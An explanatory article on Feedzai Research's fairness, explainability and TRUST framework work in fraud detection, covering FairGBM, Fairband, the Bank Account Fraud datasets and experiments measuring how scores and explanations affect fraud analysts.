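# Feedzai Research and its work on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics in fraud detection

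## Feedzai Research, its responsible-AI group and the fraud problem they study

Feedzai is a Portuguese company that sells software for detecting financial crime to financial institutions and large merchants. CMU Portugal's *CAMELOT*, a page about one of Feedzai's research projects, lists card fraud, money laundering and account-opening fraud (opening a bank account under a stolen or invented identity) among the problems the company handles. The software gives each payment or application a risk score as it comes in. The customer decides whether a given score means letting the case through, blocking it or passing it to a human analyst.

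Nuno Sebastião, Pedro Bizarro and Paulo Marques founded Feedzai. Instituto Superior Técnico's *Feedzai joins Técnico Partner Network* gives the founding year as 2008, while SiliconANGLE's *Feedzai raises $75M at $2B valuation* (2025) gives it as 2011. In October 2025 Feedzai announced $75 million in funding at a valuation above $2 billion, along with an agreement to supply the European Central Bank with fraud detection for the digital euro.

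In 2019 Feedzai's research department had a new group for fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics (FATE) in AI. Much of the group's work is about whether fraud models wrongly turn away some kinds of customer more often than others, and whether the explanations shown beside a risk score help the analysts who read them.

### The research department

Bizarro, now Chief Science Officer, leads the department. He was a professor at the University of Coimbra. According to Feedzai's August 2026 profile, *Pedro Bizarro*, he has a doctorate in computer science from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was a visiting professor at Carnegie Mellon and is now one at Instituto Superior Técnico, the University of Lisbon's engineering school.

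The department has three groups. One does AI research, a data visualization group designs displays for fraud analysts and data scientists, and a systems group works on the speed and reliability of the company's platform.

Students do a good part of the research. Feedzai says the department has supported or co-supervised 30 master's and doctoral theses. Sérgio Jesus, a co-author of many of the fairness and explanation papers, defended a doctorate at the University of Porto in September 2025 on evaluating fairness and explanations, according to Feedzai's *News*.

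Feedzai's closest university tie is with Técnico. The two signed an agreement on Monday 30 September, probably in 2019. It provided for a computer lab, two master's scholarships a year, a doctoral scholarship and a chair in machine learning for Técnico professor Mário Figueiredo. Figueiredo still held the chair in November 2026 and has co-written papers with Feedzai's research department on fairness, explanations and learning to defer (training a system to decide which cases to handle itself and which human should handle each of the others). Because Feedzai sponsors his chair, his co-authorship is not independent verification of the company's results.

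Public money has paid for some of the department's work. CAMELOT, a project on machine-learning platforms, ran from July 2020 into 2022 and brought Feedzai together with Técnico, the University of Coimbra, the Faculty of Sciences of the University of Lisbon and Carnegie Mellon. The official record, Ciências ULisboa's *CAMELOT*, lists an eligible cost of €1,305,352. The European Union covered €803,386 of that, including €503,580 for Feedzai.

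Most of CAMELOT was engineering work on limiting cloud costs while running models in real time, learning from anonymised data, and synchronising different kinds of database. Instituto Superior Técnico's *CAMELOT* also includes fair and explainable models in the main objective, but the faculty's record does not. The grant therefore overlapped with the FATE programme, though the extent is unclear. In an interview for COMPETE 2030's *Pedro Bizarro explains the origins, strengths and main results*, Bizarro credited the project with 35 publications and nine completed master's dissertations.

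Feedzai also belongs to the Center for Responsible AI, a Portuguese consortium led by the translation company Unbabel. *The Center for Responsible AI Project* (Henriques, Farinha and colleagues, 2024) describes a plan worth about €78 million for ten start-ups, eight research centres, a law firm and five large companies to develop more than 20 AI products between October 2021 and December 2025. The plan draws on Portugal's share of the EU's post-pandemic recovery fund and the members' own money. In May 2023, the center appointed Bizarro to its General Council and Pedro Saleiro, then Feedzai's Director of AI Research, to its Scientific Council (Unbabel, *Responsible artificial intelligence in Portugal appoints board*, 2023).

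The *Beneficiary form* on Portugal's transparency portal shows that by February 2026 Feedzai had received €6,161,109 from the recovery plan for its only project under the plan. The form does not name the project, but it is probably the center, since the plan funds the center.

### From FATE to TRUST

Saleiro led the FATE group from its early days. The Org, a site of staff profiles, dates his first post at Feedzai to June 2019, and PyCon DE's *Pedro Saleiro*, a speaker biography from that year, describes FATE as a new research group that he led. He came to Feedzai from the University of Chicago, where he was a postdoctoral researcher with Rayid Ghani and worked on Aequitas, an open-source toolkit for checking whether a model's errors affect some groups of people more than others.

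Ghani continued to work with the group. He, Saleiro, Jesus and Kit Rodolfa gave a tutorial on bias and fairness at the KDD conference in 2023, according to the computer-science bibliography dblp, and he co-authored two of the group's 2024 papers. The group's remit also included explainability in financial crime prevention, A/B testing, and the governance and reproducibility of models, according to an undated biography, FEP's *Pedro Saleiro*.

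Saleiro seems to have left Feedzai, but the available sources don't confirm this or give a date. An undated profile on The Org lists him as Senior Director of AI Research from August 2022 to the "present". The last paper with his name on the department's own list appeared in April 2025. He is not an author of *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), the explanation study of April 2026, or of a 2026 paper on human-AI collaboration listed in ML Anthology's *Bizarro, Pedro*. On 2 November 2026, the business newspaper Jornal de Negócios introduced him in *Pedro Saleiro* (2026) as a researcher and co-founder of another company, Opnova, though he could have helped found it while still working at Feedzai.

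There is also no obvious successor. In November 2026, the department's home page, *Building trust in AI decisions*, shows the three groups but no separate FATE group. The AI group's mission now includes being "responsible and explainable by design". Bizarro heads the whole department and is the one who presents its responsible-AI work in public.

He presents it under a new name, the TRUST framework, which Feedzai launched in March 2025 at HumanX, an AI industry conference. TRUST stands for transparent, robust, unbiased, secure and tested. In its launch announcement, Feedzai (2025) aimed the framework at businesses building generative AI, whereas most of the FATE papers study models that score payments and applications. Later versions cover AI systems in general.

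Feedzai's *Introducing the TRUST Framework for Responsible AI* defines the five headings:

- Transparent: users can understand how the system reaches decisions, trace where its data came from and keep some oversight.
- Robust: it keeps performing when conditions change or something extreme happens.
- Unbiased: it performs consistently across demographic groups, whatever a person's race, gender or religion.
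- Secure: it protects data and privacy and stays available.
- Tested: developers check it throughout its life, including whether it meets users' needs and how much computing it consumes.

The same page tells organisations to assess their systems against each heading, build the principles into development and then keep revising.

The wording of the TRUST framework is not quite settled. In his November 2025 keynote, *Responsible AI & The TRUST Framework*, Bizarro used "Universal" for the U, which still covers fairness and adds access for people with disabilities. A year later, the department's home page used "Unbiased outcomes" for the same letter.

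The keynote also includes a questionnaire with five questions for each letter. It covers, for example, whether someone runs regular bias audits, whether developers stress-test the system before deployment, and whether testing confirms that the system improves decisions. These are sensible questions, but none sets a number that a system must reach. Judging by the questionnaire, the framework is closer to a checklist than to the measurable, rigorous standard Feedzai calls it, because two companies with very different error rates could both answer yes to every question.

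TRUST does inherit FATE's research. Bizarro places the group's older papers under the new headings, including a 2021 experiment in which fraud analysts worked faster but less accurately when they had explanations than when they had only the transaction data.

### The publication record

In February 2026, Feedzai's *Publications* had 42 entries for the whole department, going back to 2017. Of these, 24 appeared at main conferences or in journals, 16 appeared only at workshops (smaller meetings held alongside a conference, where researchers often present early work), and two have no venue. The list is incomplete, since the department's news page mentions several accepted papers that are missing from it, and the department counts more than 50 peer-reviewed papers.

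Eighteen of the 42 deal with fairness, explanations, or how decisions are divided between models and analysts. One of these, an early paper on fairness-aware tuning, has no venue. The other 17 break down as follows.

| Subject | Main conferences and journals | Workshops only |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | ICDM 2021, NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2023, ECAI 2024, JMLR 2024 | KDD 2022, ICLR 2023 |
| Explanations | KDD 2021, FAccT 2021, AAAI 2024, CLeaR 2024 | NeurIPS 2020, ICLR 2022, ICLR 2023 |
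| Dividing decisions between models and analysts | TMLR 2024, Scientific Data 2025 | ICAIF 2023 |

This is a solid record for a company like Feedzai. KDD, ICLR, NeurIPS and AAAI are among the leading conferences in data mining and AI, FAccT is the main conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, and JMLR is a long-established machine-learning journal.

Readers can misjudge a paper by its venue's name, though, because some of these venues also publish papers on datasets and software. The NeurIPS 2022 paper, which introduced the synthetic Bank Account Fraud datasets, was in the datasets and benchmarks track. The JMLR paper describes a new version of Aequitas, and ML Anthology lists it in the journal's open-source software section. The ICLR 2023 paper, by contrast, presents a new training method, FairGBM. The April 2026 explanation study has since become a main-conference paper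 too, in the evaluations and datasets track of NeurIPS 2026.

### Why fairness matters in fraud detection

A fraud model can err by missing a fraudster, which costs the bank money, or by flagging an honest person. If the bank acts on the flag, that person may not get an account, and it is hard to receive wages or pay rent without one.

Honest applicants wrongly flagged as fraudsters easily outnumber the frauds. Suppose 100,000 honest people apply for an account and fraudsters send in another 1,000 applications, so that about 1% are fraudulent, roughly the share in the real account-opening data that Feedzai's researchers use. A model that wrongly flags 5% of the honest applicants flags 5,000 people. Even if it also catches every fraudulent application, five in six of the applications it flags come from honest people.

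Two rates describe how well a model does. Fraud recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of all fraud cases that the model catches. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of legitimate customers or transactions that it wrongly flags:

fraud recall = frauds flagged / all frauds

FPR = legitimate cases flagged / all legitimate cases

The bank picks a cutoff and treats every score above it as suspicious. A lower cutoff catches more fraud but also flags more honest people. A common way to handle this trade-off is to cap the false positive rate (FPR), at 5% for example, and look for the model with the highest recall under that cap.

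A cap on the overall rate doesn't limit the rate within any one group. In an invented example, 80,000 of 100,000 legitimate applicants are younger and 20,000 are older. The bank rejects 4% of the younger applicants (3,200) and 9% of the older ones (1,800). That makes 5,000 wrongful rejections, exactly 5% of legitimate applicants, so the model meets the cap. But a legitimate older applicant is more than twice as likely to be rejected as a legitimate younger one, and older people account for 36% of the wrongful rejections despite being only a fifth of the legitimate applicants.

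Predictive equality is the fairness criterion that rules this out. It requires every group to have the same FPR. Researchers can measure how far a model falls short by dividing the lowest group FPR by the highest. This fairness ratio is 100% when the rates are equal. In the example it is 4 / 9, or 44%.

Other fairness criteria exist, and in general a model cannot satisfy them all. For example, a model that catches half of the fraud and wrongly flags 5% of honest people in each of two groups satisfies predictive equality. But if 1% of applications in one group are fraudulent and 2% in the other, about 9% of flagged applicants in the first group are fraudsters, against about 17% in the second. The model therefore fails a criterion that requires flags to be right equally often in both groups.

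In the keynote, Bizarro advises choosing one fairness criterion to suit the problem, using a decision tree from Aequitas. For an intervention that can hurt people, where the main concern is harm to those who did nothing to deserve it, the tree leads to equal false positive rates. Refusing someone a bank account fits that description. He also warns against deleting age or another protected attribute from the data, because without it nobody can measure the gap between groups.

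The fairness ratio also doesn't show how high the rates are. Rates of 0.4% and 0.9% give the same 44% as rates of 4% and 9%, though far fewer people are wrongly rejected. A bank could also reach 100% by wrongly rejecting 9% of both groups, which would help no one. The cap prevents this. In the example, equal treatment under the cap means a rate of 5% for both groups: 4,000 younger people and 1,000 older ones. The total is still 5,000, but 800 wrongful rejections have moved from older applicants to younger ones.

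The ratio also doesn't measure how much fraud the model catches, so it needs to be read alongside recall. Bizarro's keynote plots one against the other, and he claims that developers no longer have to choose between them. For that to hold, a method has to raise the fairness ratio under the same cap while catching as much fraud as before.

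## Tests of fairness methods on bank and benchmark data

Feedzai's researchers have proposed two ways to make a fraud model fairer without giving up much recall. Fairband searches through many candidate models for one that does well on both fairness and recall, and FairGBM changes how the model is trained. They tested both methods on the same private dataset of bank account applications.

### The account-opening dataset

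*FairGBM* (Cruz, Belém and colleagues, 2022) describes a dataset of over 500,000 online applications to a large European consumer bank for an account with a line of credit. The data cover eight months and include 67 features per applicant, most of them aggregates such as the number of applications in the last hour. The fraud labels are based on what happened on each account in its first few months.

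About 1% of the applications are fraudulent, though the monthly rate ranges from 0.85% to 1.5% and is higher in the later months. For FairGBM, the researchers trained on the first six months, chose between models on the seventh and tested on the eighth. Fraudsters change their tactics, so mixing the months at random would have made the models look better than they are.

The business requirement is that a model may block at most 5% of legitimate applicants, and the researchers measure recall at that limit. Accuracy would be a poor measure, since a model that never flagged anyone would be right 99% of the time. To assess fairness, they compare the false positive rates of applicants under 50 and applicants aged 50 or over. The older group has about twice the fraud rate of the younger one. Jesus, Pombal and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Turning the Tables* that this is because banks give older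 customers larger credit lines, which makes their identities worth more to a fraudster.

### Fairband

Before a fraud model goes live, data scientists typically train hundreds of candidates with different hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the type of model or the number of trees) and keep the one that performs best. In *Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization*, Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues (2021) found that candidates with similar recall can have very different fairness ratios. Data scientists who choose on recall alone therefore pass over fairer models with nearly the same recall.

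Fairband is a modified version of Hyperband, an existing search method that saves computing time by dropping weak candidates early. It works like this:

1. Draw 81 random configurations and train each on about 1.2% of the training data.
2. Score each one as α × recall + (1 − α) × fairness ratio, where α is a number between 0 and 1.
3. Keep the best third and train those 27 on three times as much data.
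4. Repeat until one configuration remains, trained on all the data.

The method then runs four more rounds that start with fewer candidates and more data, in case the small samples gave a misleading ranking. Ordinary Hyperband is the same procedure with α set to 1.

Choosing α by hand requires some idea of how much recall a bank would trade for fairness. The automatic version sets it from the candidates tried so far:

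α = 0.5 × (average fairness − average recall) + 0.5

If the candidates average 60% recall but only 30% fairness, α is 0.35 and the search gives more weight to fairness. If they are fair but miss a lot of fraud, α goes up.

Cruz and colleagues averaged the results over 15 runs. On the test data, the models from ordinary Hyperband had a fairness ratio of 35.2% and caught 68.4% of the fraud. With automatic α, Fairband's models had a ratio of 74.2% and caught 64.0% of the fraud. With α fixed at 0.5, the ratio reached 81.3%, but the models caught 52.6% of the fraud.

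About a fifth of the applicants are in the older group. If a model rejects the full 5% of legitimate applicants that it is allowed to, a ratio of 35.2% means it rejects roughly 10% of legitimate older applicants and under 4% of younger ones. At a ratio of 74.2%, the rates are about 6% and just under 5%.

The researchers estimate from past applications that the fairer models would approve 411 more legitimate older applicants a month. They report no live trial. Because the fairer models are held to the same cap as the others, they would also wrongly reject about 411 more younger applicants a month.

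The bank also misses more fraud. The dataset's size suggests 60,000 to 80,000 applications a month. If 1% are fraudulent, losing 4.4 points of recall lets through about 25 to 35 more frauds a month. Fairband makes the trade-off between fairness and recall much smaller, but doesn't remove it.

### FairGBM

FairGBM builds on LightGBM, a common program for training gradient-boosted trees, which are models made of many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of those before it. In FairGBM, each new tree is also fitted to correct unfairness.

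A false positive rate is hard to use in training because it depends on a count. An application is either above the cutoff or below it, so a small change in its score usually leaves the count unchanged and doesn't indicate how the training algorithm should adjust the model. Cruz and colleagues replace the count with a smooth penalty, log(1 + eˢ), where s is the model's raw score for a legitimate applicant. The penalty is close to zero for very low scores and grows as the score rises.

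The quantity at the centre of the method is:

L̃(f, λ) = L(f) + Σᵢ λᵢ c̃ᵢ(f)

Here f is the model and L(f) is its ordinary prediction error. For each group i, c̃ᵢ(f) is the highest smoothed false positive rate of any group minus the rate for group i. The weight λᵢ determines how much this gap counts.

Training alternates between two opposing steps. The first adds a tree that lowers the total. The second measures the actual false positive rates, without the smoothing, and raises the weight on any gap that is too large. All the weights start at zero, so the first tree is trained only to catch fraud. If a gap remains too large, its weight keeps growing, which increasingly pushes later trees to reduce it.

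The researchers add the 5% cap as one more constraint. This ties the result to a single cutoff, and they warn that rates that are equal at that cutoff probably won't be equal at others. A bank that later moved its cutoff would have to check the rates again and perhaps retrain the model.

The researchers gave each method a budget of 100 trained models and picked the winner using the same weighted score as Fairband, this time with α = 0.75. The two rival fairness methods, grid search and reweighing, come from the open-source toolkit fairlearn. Both train LightGBM models with different weights on the fairness constraints. Grid search tries a fixed set of weights, while reweighing draws them at random.

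| Method | Fairness ratio (%) | Recall (%) | Total training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairGBM | 87.5 ± 3.4 | 65.9 ± 1.6 | 3.5 |
| LightGBM | 66.6 ± 14.9 | 61.1 ± 2.9 | 1.4 |
| Grid search | 98.4 ± 1.7 | 23.7 ± 3.6 | 21.4 |
| Reweighing | 84.6 ± 20.9 | 37.4 ± 8.9 | 10.3 |

When α, the weight on recall in the model-selection score, is 0.75, FairGBM beats plain LightGBM on both fairness and recall. The recall advantage comes from this choice of α, because fairness makes up a quarter of the score, which excludes the LightGBM models that catch the most fraud. At α = 0.95, the selected LightGBM models have 67.3% recall and a fairness ratio of 36.0%, while FairGBM has 66.6% recall and a fairness ratio of 80.2%. The difference in recall is not statistically significant.

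FairGBM catches about as much fraud as the best ordinary models on this dataset, with more than double the fairness ratio. This result supports Bizarro's claim that there is no need to choose between catching fraud and being fair.

The ± figures come from repeatedly drawing 20 of the trained models and picking the best, so they show how much the result depends on which configurations someone happens to try. LightGBM's wide spread means that a team could get a reasonably fair model or a very unfair one by luck. The figures don't measure how the methods would perform at another bank.

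The alternatives to FairGBM in the fraud test were also weak. Grid search reached near-perfect fairness but caught barely a third as much fraud as FairGBM, too little for a bank to accept. The strongest alternative on public data was another fairlearn method, exponentiated gradient, which combines several models under fairness constraints. Cruz and colleagues left it out of the fraud test because it outputs only yes-or-no decisions and so cannot be tuned to a 5% cap. That is a reasonable ground, though the Fairband study did run it on the account-opening data, using single decision trees. One of those models was among the best available trade-offs, but Fairband's search never selected it.

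The comparison on ACSIncome, a public dataset of 1.6 million US census records, included exponentiated gradient. The task is to predict who earns over $50,000, and a model is fair if it misses the same share of high earners among women and men. FairGBM reached 99.3% fairness and 81.7% accuracy, against 93.8% and 81.6% for exponentiated gradient and 74.6% and 81.1% for LightGBM. Training took 9.9 hours for FairGBM and 99.4 hours for exponentiated gradient. On four other census datasets, FairGBM was ahead once and tied three times, so its advantage in speed is more consistent than its advantage in fairness.

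### Separate cutoffs for each group

A much simpler way to equalise false positive rates is to train an ordinary model and then give each group its own cutoff, chosen so that 5% of that group's legitimate applicants score above it. This is a form of post-processing, which adjusts decisions after training. The FairGBM experiments don't include it. Cruz and colleagues argue that it can give poor trade-offs and that it requires the protected attribute at the time of decision.

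André Cruz, FairGBM's first author, later tested the first of these objections and rejected it. He had moved to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, where he worked with Moritz Hardt, one of the researchers who proposed the post-processing method in 2016. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) trained 11,000 models using 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method, including FairGBM.

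They thought earlier comparisons had been unfair to post-processing in two ways. Researchers had usually required it to produce exactly equal error rates while allowing other methods some difference. They had also compared methods built on different underlying models, so a method could perform better just because its model was better.

To deal with the second problem, Cruz and Hardt "unprocessed" each model. They reset its group cutoffs to minimize errors, ignoring fairness, to measure how good its scores were. Then they took the model with the highest accuracy after this step and adjusted its cutoffs to reach every level of fairness. On every dataset, the result matched or beat all the other models.

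There is a theoretical reason to expect this. If a model's scores are close to the true probabilities, adjusting the thresholds is close to the best anyone can do. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) proves a related result, that the best possible trade-offs come from applying group-specific thresholds to the true probabilities. A method that reaches such a trade-off through training has in effect learned separate thresholds, even if they are not explicit.

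The experiments don't show whether the findings hold for fraud detection. They used census and medical-survey data, with race as the protected attribute, and measured accuracy. The fairness goal was to equalise both false positives and missed cases. Fraud models have far fewer positive examples to learn from, and their scores may be further from the true probabilities. The results were noticeably less certain on the medical survey, the smallest dataset. In three of the five main census tasks, a fairness method produced the most accurate model, so such methods can still help by producing better scores.

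*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) studied post-processing in eight settings, including credit and agricultural lending, and found that its effectiveness varied with the domain and the model.

The objection that post-processing needs the protected attribute is weak in practice for age, which a bank normally knows from the application. It is much stronger for ethnicity or religion, since the bank would have to ask every applicant. However, *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) presents a version that works without the attribute at decision time, although versions that use it were generally more accurate and in most cases fairer.

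The law may be a bigger obstacle to separate thresholds. According to *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026), basing them on protected characteristics is unlawful disparate treatment in many tightly regulated fields, even where they give the best trade-off. Disparate treatment is a US legal concept, and the rules for a European bank may differ. Still, a bank could have good reason to prefer FairGBM, which needs the protected attribute only for training, even if separate thresholds worked just as well. Neither paper compared the two methods on the account-opening data.

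### The Bank Account Fraud datasets

Outsiders can't check the account-opening results because the data are private. In 2022 Feedzai released the Bank Account Fraud (BAF) suite, six synthetic datasets modelled on the same kind of account applications. Each has a million rows and covers eight months.

Jesus and colleagues first cut the original features to 30 by keeping those their best LightGBM models relied on most and then removing redundant ones by hand. They added random noise to every column and grouped ages and incomes into bands, so that the generator never received anyone's exact details.

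The generator is a CTGAN, a type of generative adversarial network for tables. One neural network produces artificial rows, a second learns to tell them from real ones, and training them against each other improves both. The researchers trained 70 CTGANs, drew 2.5 million rows from each, and kept a million whose monthly volumes and fraud rates matched those of the original data. To choose among the resulting datasets, they checked whether models trained on artificial data worked on real data and vice versa, and whether the columns had similar distributions and correlations to those in the real data.

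The base dataset resembles the original. The other five contain deliberate biases. In two of them, the bias disappears after the first six months, so a model learns a pattern that no longer holds in the test data.

| Dataset | Younger / older applicants | Fraud rate, younger / older | What makes it hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 77% / 23% | 0.9% / 1.8% | The original's own imbalances |
| Variant I | 90% / 10% | 1.1% / 1.1% | A very small older group |
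| Variant II | 50% / 50% | 0.4% / 1.9% | A wider gap in fraud rates |
| Variant III | 50% / 50% | 1.1% / 1.1% | Fraud is easier to spot among the younger |
| Variant IV | 50% / 50% | 0.3% / 1.7%, later 1.5% / 1.5% | The gap in fraud rates disappears |
| Variant V | 50% / 50% | 1.1% / 1.1% | Fraud is easier to spot among the younger, then equally hard in both groups |

Jesus and colleagues trained 100 ordinary LightGBM models on each dataset. On the base dataset, the models with the highest recall had fairness ratios of around 30%, so a legitimate older applicant was over three times as likely to be flagged as a legitimate younger one. LightGBM's best-performing models on the private data had a similar ratio, about 33%. The top models on the base dataset were often not the best on the variants, especially IV and V. A bank that picks a model using last year's data could have the same problem.

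### How different biases lead to unfairness

In a companion study, *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions*, Pombal, Cruz and colleagues (2022) examined these biases one at a time. They randomly assigned each applicant in the real account-opening data to an invented group, A or B. By controlling how the groups related to fraud, they could see how each kind of bias affected six types of model. They repeated each experiment with ten random assignments.

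When the groups differed only in size, the models were fair on average. But when one group made up 1% of applicants, individual models could be quite unfair to either group by chance. An audit of a small minority could therefore report a gap that doesn't exist or miss a real one.

When one group had more fraud, its honest members were flagged more often and its fraudsters were missed less often. In this case, either hiding group membership from the model or equalising the groups' fraud rates in the training data was enough to balance the error rates.

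Those remedies failed when both groups had the same fraud rate but fraud in group A was harder to recognise. The models then flagged more honest people in group A and missed more of its fraud. Equalising fraud rates could not help because they were already equal. Hiding the group widened the gap in false positive rates, which adds to Bizarro's case against simply deleting age from the data. Random forests (models that average many decision trees) were the fairest type of model under the other biases but the least fair under this one.

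Wrong labels in the training data could make the models more or less fair. When the researchers falsely labelled some honest members of group A as fraudsters, the models treated the whole group more harshly. When they instead relabelled some frauds in a high-fraud group as legitimate until the groups' fraud rates matched, the models became fairer.

### Use of BAF by outside researchers

Researchers outside Feedzai have used the suite mostly to test their own methods. *Fair for a few* (2025) uses the base dataset to show the limits of earlier fairness fixes when fraud cases and members of one group are both rare. *Reinforcement-Guided Hyper-Heuristic Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) uses the suite as a fairness benchmark for a fraud detector built on spiking neural networks, which imitate the pulses of biological neurons.

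*Efficient and Interpretable Transformer for Counterfactual Fairness* (2026) uses the base dataset to test a different kind of fairness, in which a decision would stay the same if the applicant belonged to another group. The new method did well on that measure with little loss of performance, but the method doesn't guarantee equal error rates between groups.

The most relevant criticism of BAF is indirect. *Synthetic Tabular Generators Fail to Preserve Behavioral Fraud Patterns* (2026) reports that four generators, including CTGAN, failed to preserve patterns in timing, in how quickly events follow one another and in activity across several accounts when tested on two sets of transaction data. BAF was not part of the benchmark, but it probably has a similar weakness. Its generator handles time only through a column for the month and doesn't model a fraudster's series of linked applications,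 so a method that performs best on BAF could still miss organised fraud.

Jesus and colleagues say that BAF is for evaluating methods and that nobody should use a model trained on it to detect real fraud.

### What past applications can't show

The real data leave out applicants the bank turned away, because a bank finds out whether an applicant was honest only if it opens the account. Jesus and colleagues say that this bank did minimal screening, with only legal checks and basic eligibility rules. At a bank that already uses a strict fraud model, the missing applicants would include people the model wrongly rejected, so a fairness test couldn't count them.

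Fraudsters also react to the model in use, and only a live trial, not old records, could measure how they would react to a new one. If a bank became more lenient towards older applicants, for example, stolen identities of older people might become more attractive, and recall could fall below its level in the test.

The tests treat every flag as a rejection, but an analyst who reviews a case may overrule the model. The error rates customers experience then also depend on the analyst and on what the software shows the analyst.

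## Experiments with real and simulated fraud analysts

### What an analyst sees

Analysts mostly decide cases in the review band, the middle range of risk scores where the model is least certain. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes the band at a large online retailer, where scores run from 0 to 1,000. The system normally approved transactions scoring under 500 (82.1% of the total) and declined those over 617 (3.2%). Analysts reviewed the transactions in between, plus some that the retailer's own rules flagged.

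For each transaction, the analyst sees the addresses, the items, the buyer's device and location, and the history of the card or account. The software can also show the risk score and a post-hoc explanation, which describes how the finished model produced that score. In the retailer experiments, the explanation listed the six features that affected the score most, in red if they raised it and green if they lowered it.

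Many such lists show Shapley values, which come from game theory. If a transaction's features all start hidden and are revealed one at a time, a feature's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that feature is revealed, taken over every possible order.

Suppose the score is 200 with no information, 500 with only the shipping address, 300 with only the device and 700 with both. Revealing the address adds 300 points if it comes first and 400 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 350. The device adds 100 or 200, which makes 150. Together they account for the full rise from 200 to 700. The general formula is:

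φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here d is the number of features, v(S) is the expected score when only the features in S are visible, and the sum covers every set S that leaves out feature i. The first bracket is the fraction of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

With d features there are 2ᵈ sets of features, so programs avoid evaluating every one. TreeSHAP is a fast method for models made of decision trees, while KernelSHAP works with any model and estimates the Shapley values from a sample of the sets.

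Some fraud models process a customer's transactions as a sequence, so a score can depend on what happened several payments ago. Feedzai's open-source tool TimeSHAP extends KernelSHAP to these models. Its explanations can attribute a score to earlier events as well as to features of the current payment.

### Three analysts and a half-fraud sample

The group's first experiment with analysts tested whether risk scores and explanations improve their decisions. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) had three professional fraud analysts review 1,300 real transactions from the retailer's review band. The analysts first saw only the transaction data, then also the risk score, and finally an explanation as well.

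The researchers compared three explanation methods: TreeSHAP; LIME, which alters a transaction thousands of times and fits a simple model to the resulting scores; and TreeInterpreter, which adds up how the score changes along the branches of each tree. They resampled the data so that half the transactions were fraudulent, which meant guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Information shown | Transactions | Accuracy (%) | Fraud recall (%) | FPR (%) | Mean time (seconds) |
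|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0 | 35.9 | 15.7 | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0 | 25.0 | 19.6 | 44.6 |
| With LIME | 300 | 58.6 | 27.0 | 10.1 | 50.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5 | 25.6 | 12.7 | 43.0 |
| With TreeSHAP | 300 | 59.7 | 31.1 | 12.0 | 45.7 |

With the score, the analysts were about 25% faster, but their accuracy fell to barely better than chance. Explanations seemed to restore most of the lost accuracy while keeping much of the speed gain.

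The evidence on speed is stronger than the evidence on accuracy. Jesus and colleagues call the 11-point drop significant, but its p-value was 0.08, above the usual 0.05 threshold. Accuracy with the explanations did not differ significantly from accuracy in either of the other conditions, even by their looser standard.

The three methods also produced different explanations for the same scores. LIME and TreeInterpreter had only 23.5% of their listed features in common, and one feature appeared in 89.7% of LIME's explanations. The features an analyst sees listed as reasons for a score therefore depend partly on the method used.

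### The same analysts with the real fraud rate

The follow-up by researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Feedzai, published at the AAAI conference in 2024, used the same retailer and the same three analysts. Each analyst reviewed transactions they had not seen before. This time 15% were fraudulent, matching the real rate in the review band, and analysts could escalate a case to a senior colleague as they would at work.

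Amarasinghe and colleagues tested seven conditions with 500 transactions each. Two conditions used placebo explanations, one listing randomly chosen features and the other listing irrelevant details, such as the last two digits of the buyer's IP address. If a placebo worked as well as a real explanation, the real explanation's content could not be what helped.

They also replaced accuracy as the main measure with percent dollar regret (PDR):

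PDR = revenue lost through wrong decisions / revenue possible with perfect decisions

The researchers assumed that a legitimate $100 purchase is worth $400 to the retailer, because the customer will probably return. Declining it by mistake costs the retailer $80 on average, since half of these customers pay another way and only one in ten leaves for good. Approving a fraudulent $100 purchase costs $300. By these rough estimates, which are based partly on the analysts' opinions, a missed fraud costs almost four times as much as a wrongful decline.

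Accuracy would be a misleading measure, as in the account-opening tests. An analyst who approved every purchase would be right 85% of the time, more often than the real analysts were in any condition. But if frauds and legitimate purchases had the same average value, that analyst's PDR would be about 13%, worse than any result in the experiment.

| Information shown | PDR (%) | Mean time (seconds) | Accuracy (%) | Fraud recall (%) | Escalated (%) |
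|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 48.6 | 5.9 |
| Data and score | 8.9 | 51.3 | 82.2 | 49.3 | 2.2 |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7 | 67.3 | 81.9 | 38.4 | 3.2 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0 | 65.6 | 80.9 | 40.5 | 2.8 |
| With LIME | 11.6 | 57.7 | 83.2 | 38.7 | 2.6 |
| With random features | 9.0 | 56.3 | 82.7 | 38.7 | 1.2 |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7 | 62.2 | 81.2 | 29.9 | 1.6 |

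With the score, the mean decision time fell from 79.2 to 51.3 seconds. These averages seem to include the ten extra minutes that the researchers count for each escalated case. If so, fewer escalations account for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved. Accuracy also rose, mainly because the analysts declined fewer legitimate purchases. Those mistakes cost little, so the change in PDR was not significant.

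Adding explanations to the score did not significantly improve PDR, accuracy or recall. TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower, by 16 and 14 seconds. The placebos led to similar decisions. Feedzai's products show explanations beside scores, so the company had no obvious reason to want this result.

Recall was 9 to 11 points lower with the three real explanation methods than with the score alone. The difference was not statistically significant, but the explanations could still have lowered recall, because each condition had only about 75 frauds, too few to tell a real fall of that size from chance.

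The analysts nevertheless felt surer of their decisions with real explanations, reporting that they were sure of 27% to 36% of them, compared with 24% with the score alone. They rated the placebos as much poorer information, but their decisions were no worse with them. In interviews afterwards, one analyst described ignoring explanations that made no sense, while another had carefully checked them against the data. The analysts wanted to know how accurate an explanation had been on past transactions and whether it matched their team's earlier decisions.

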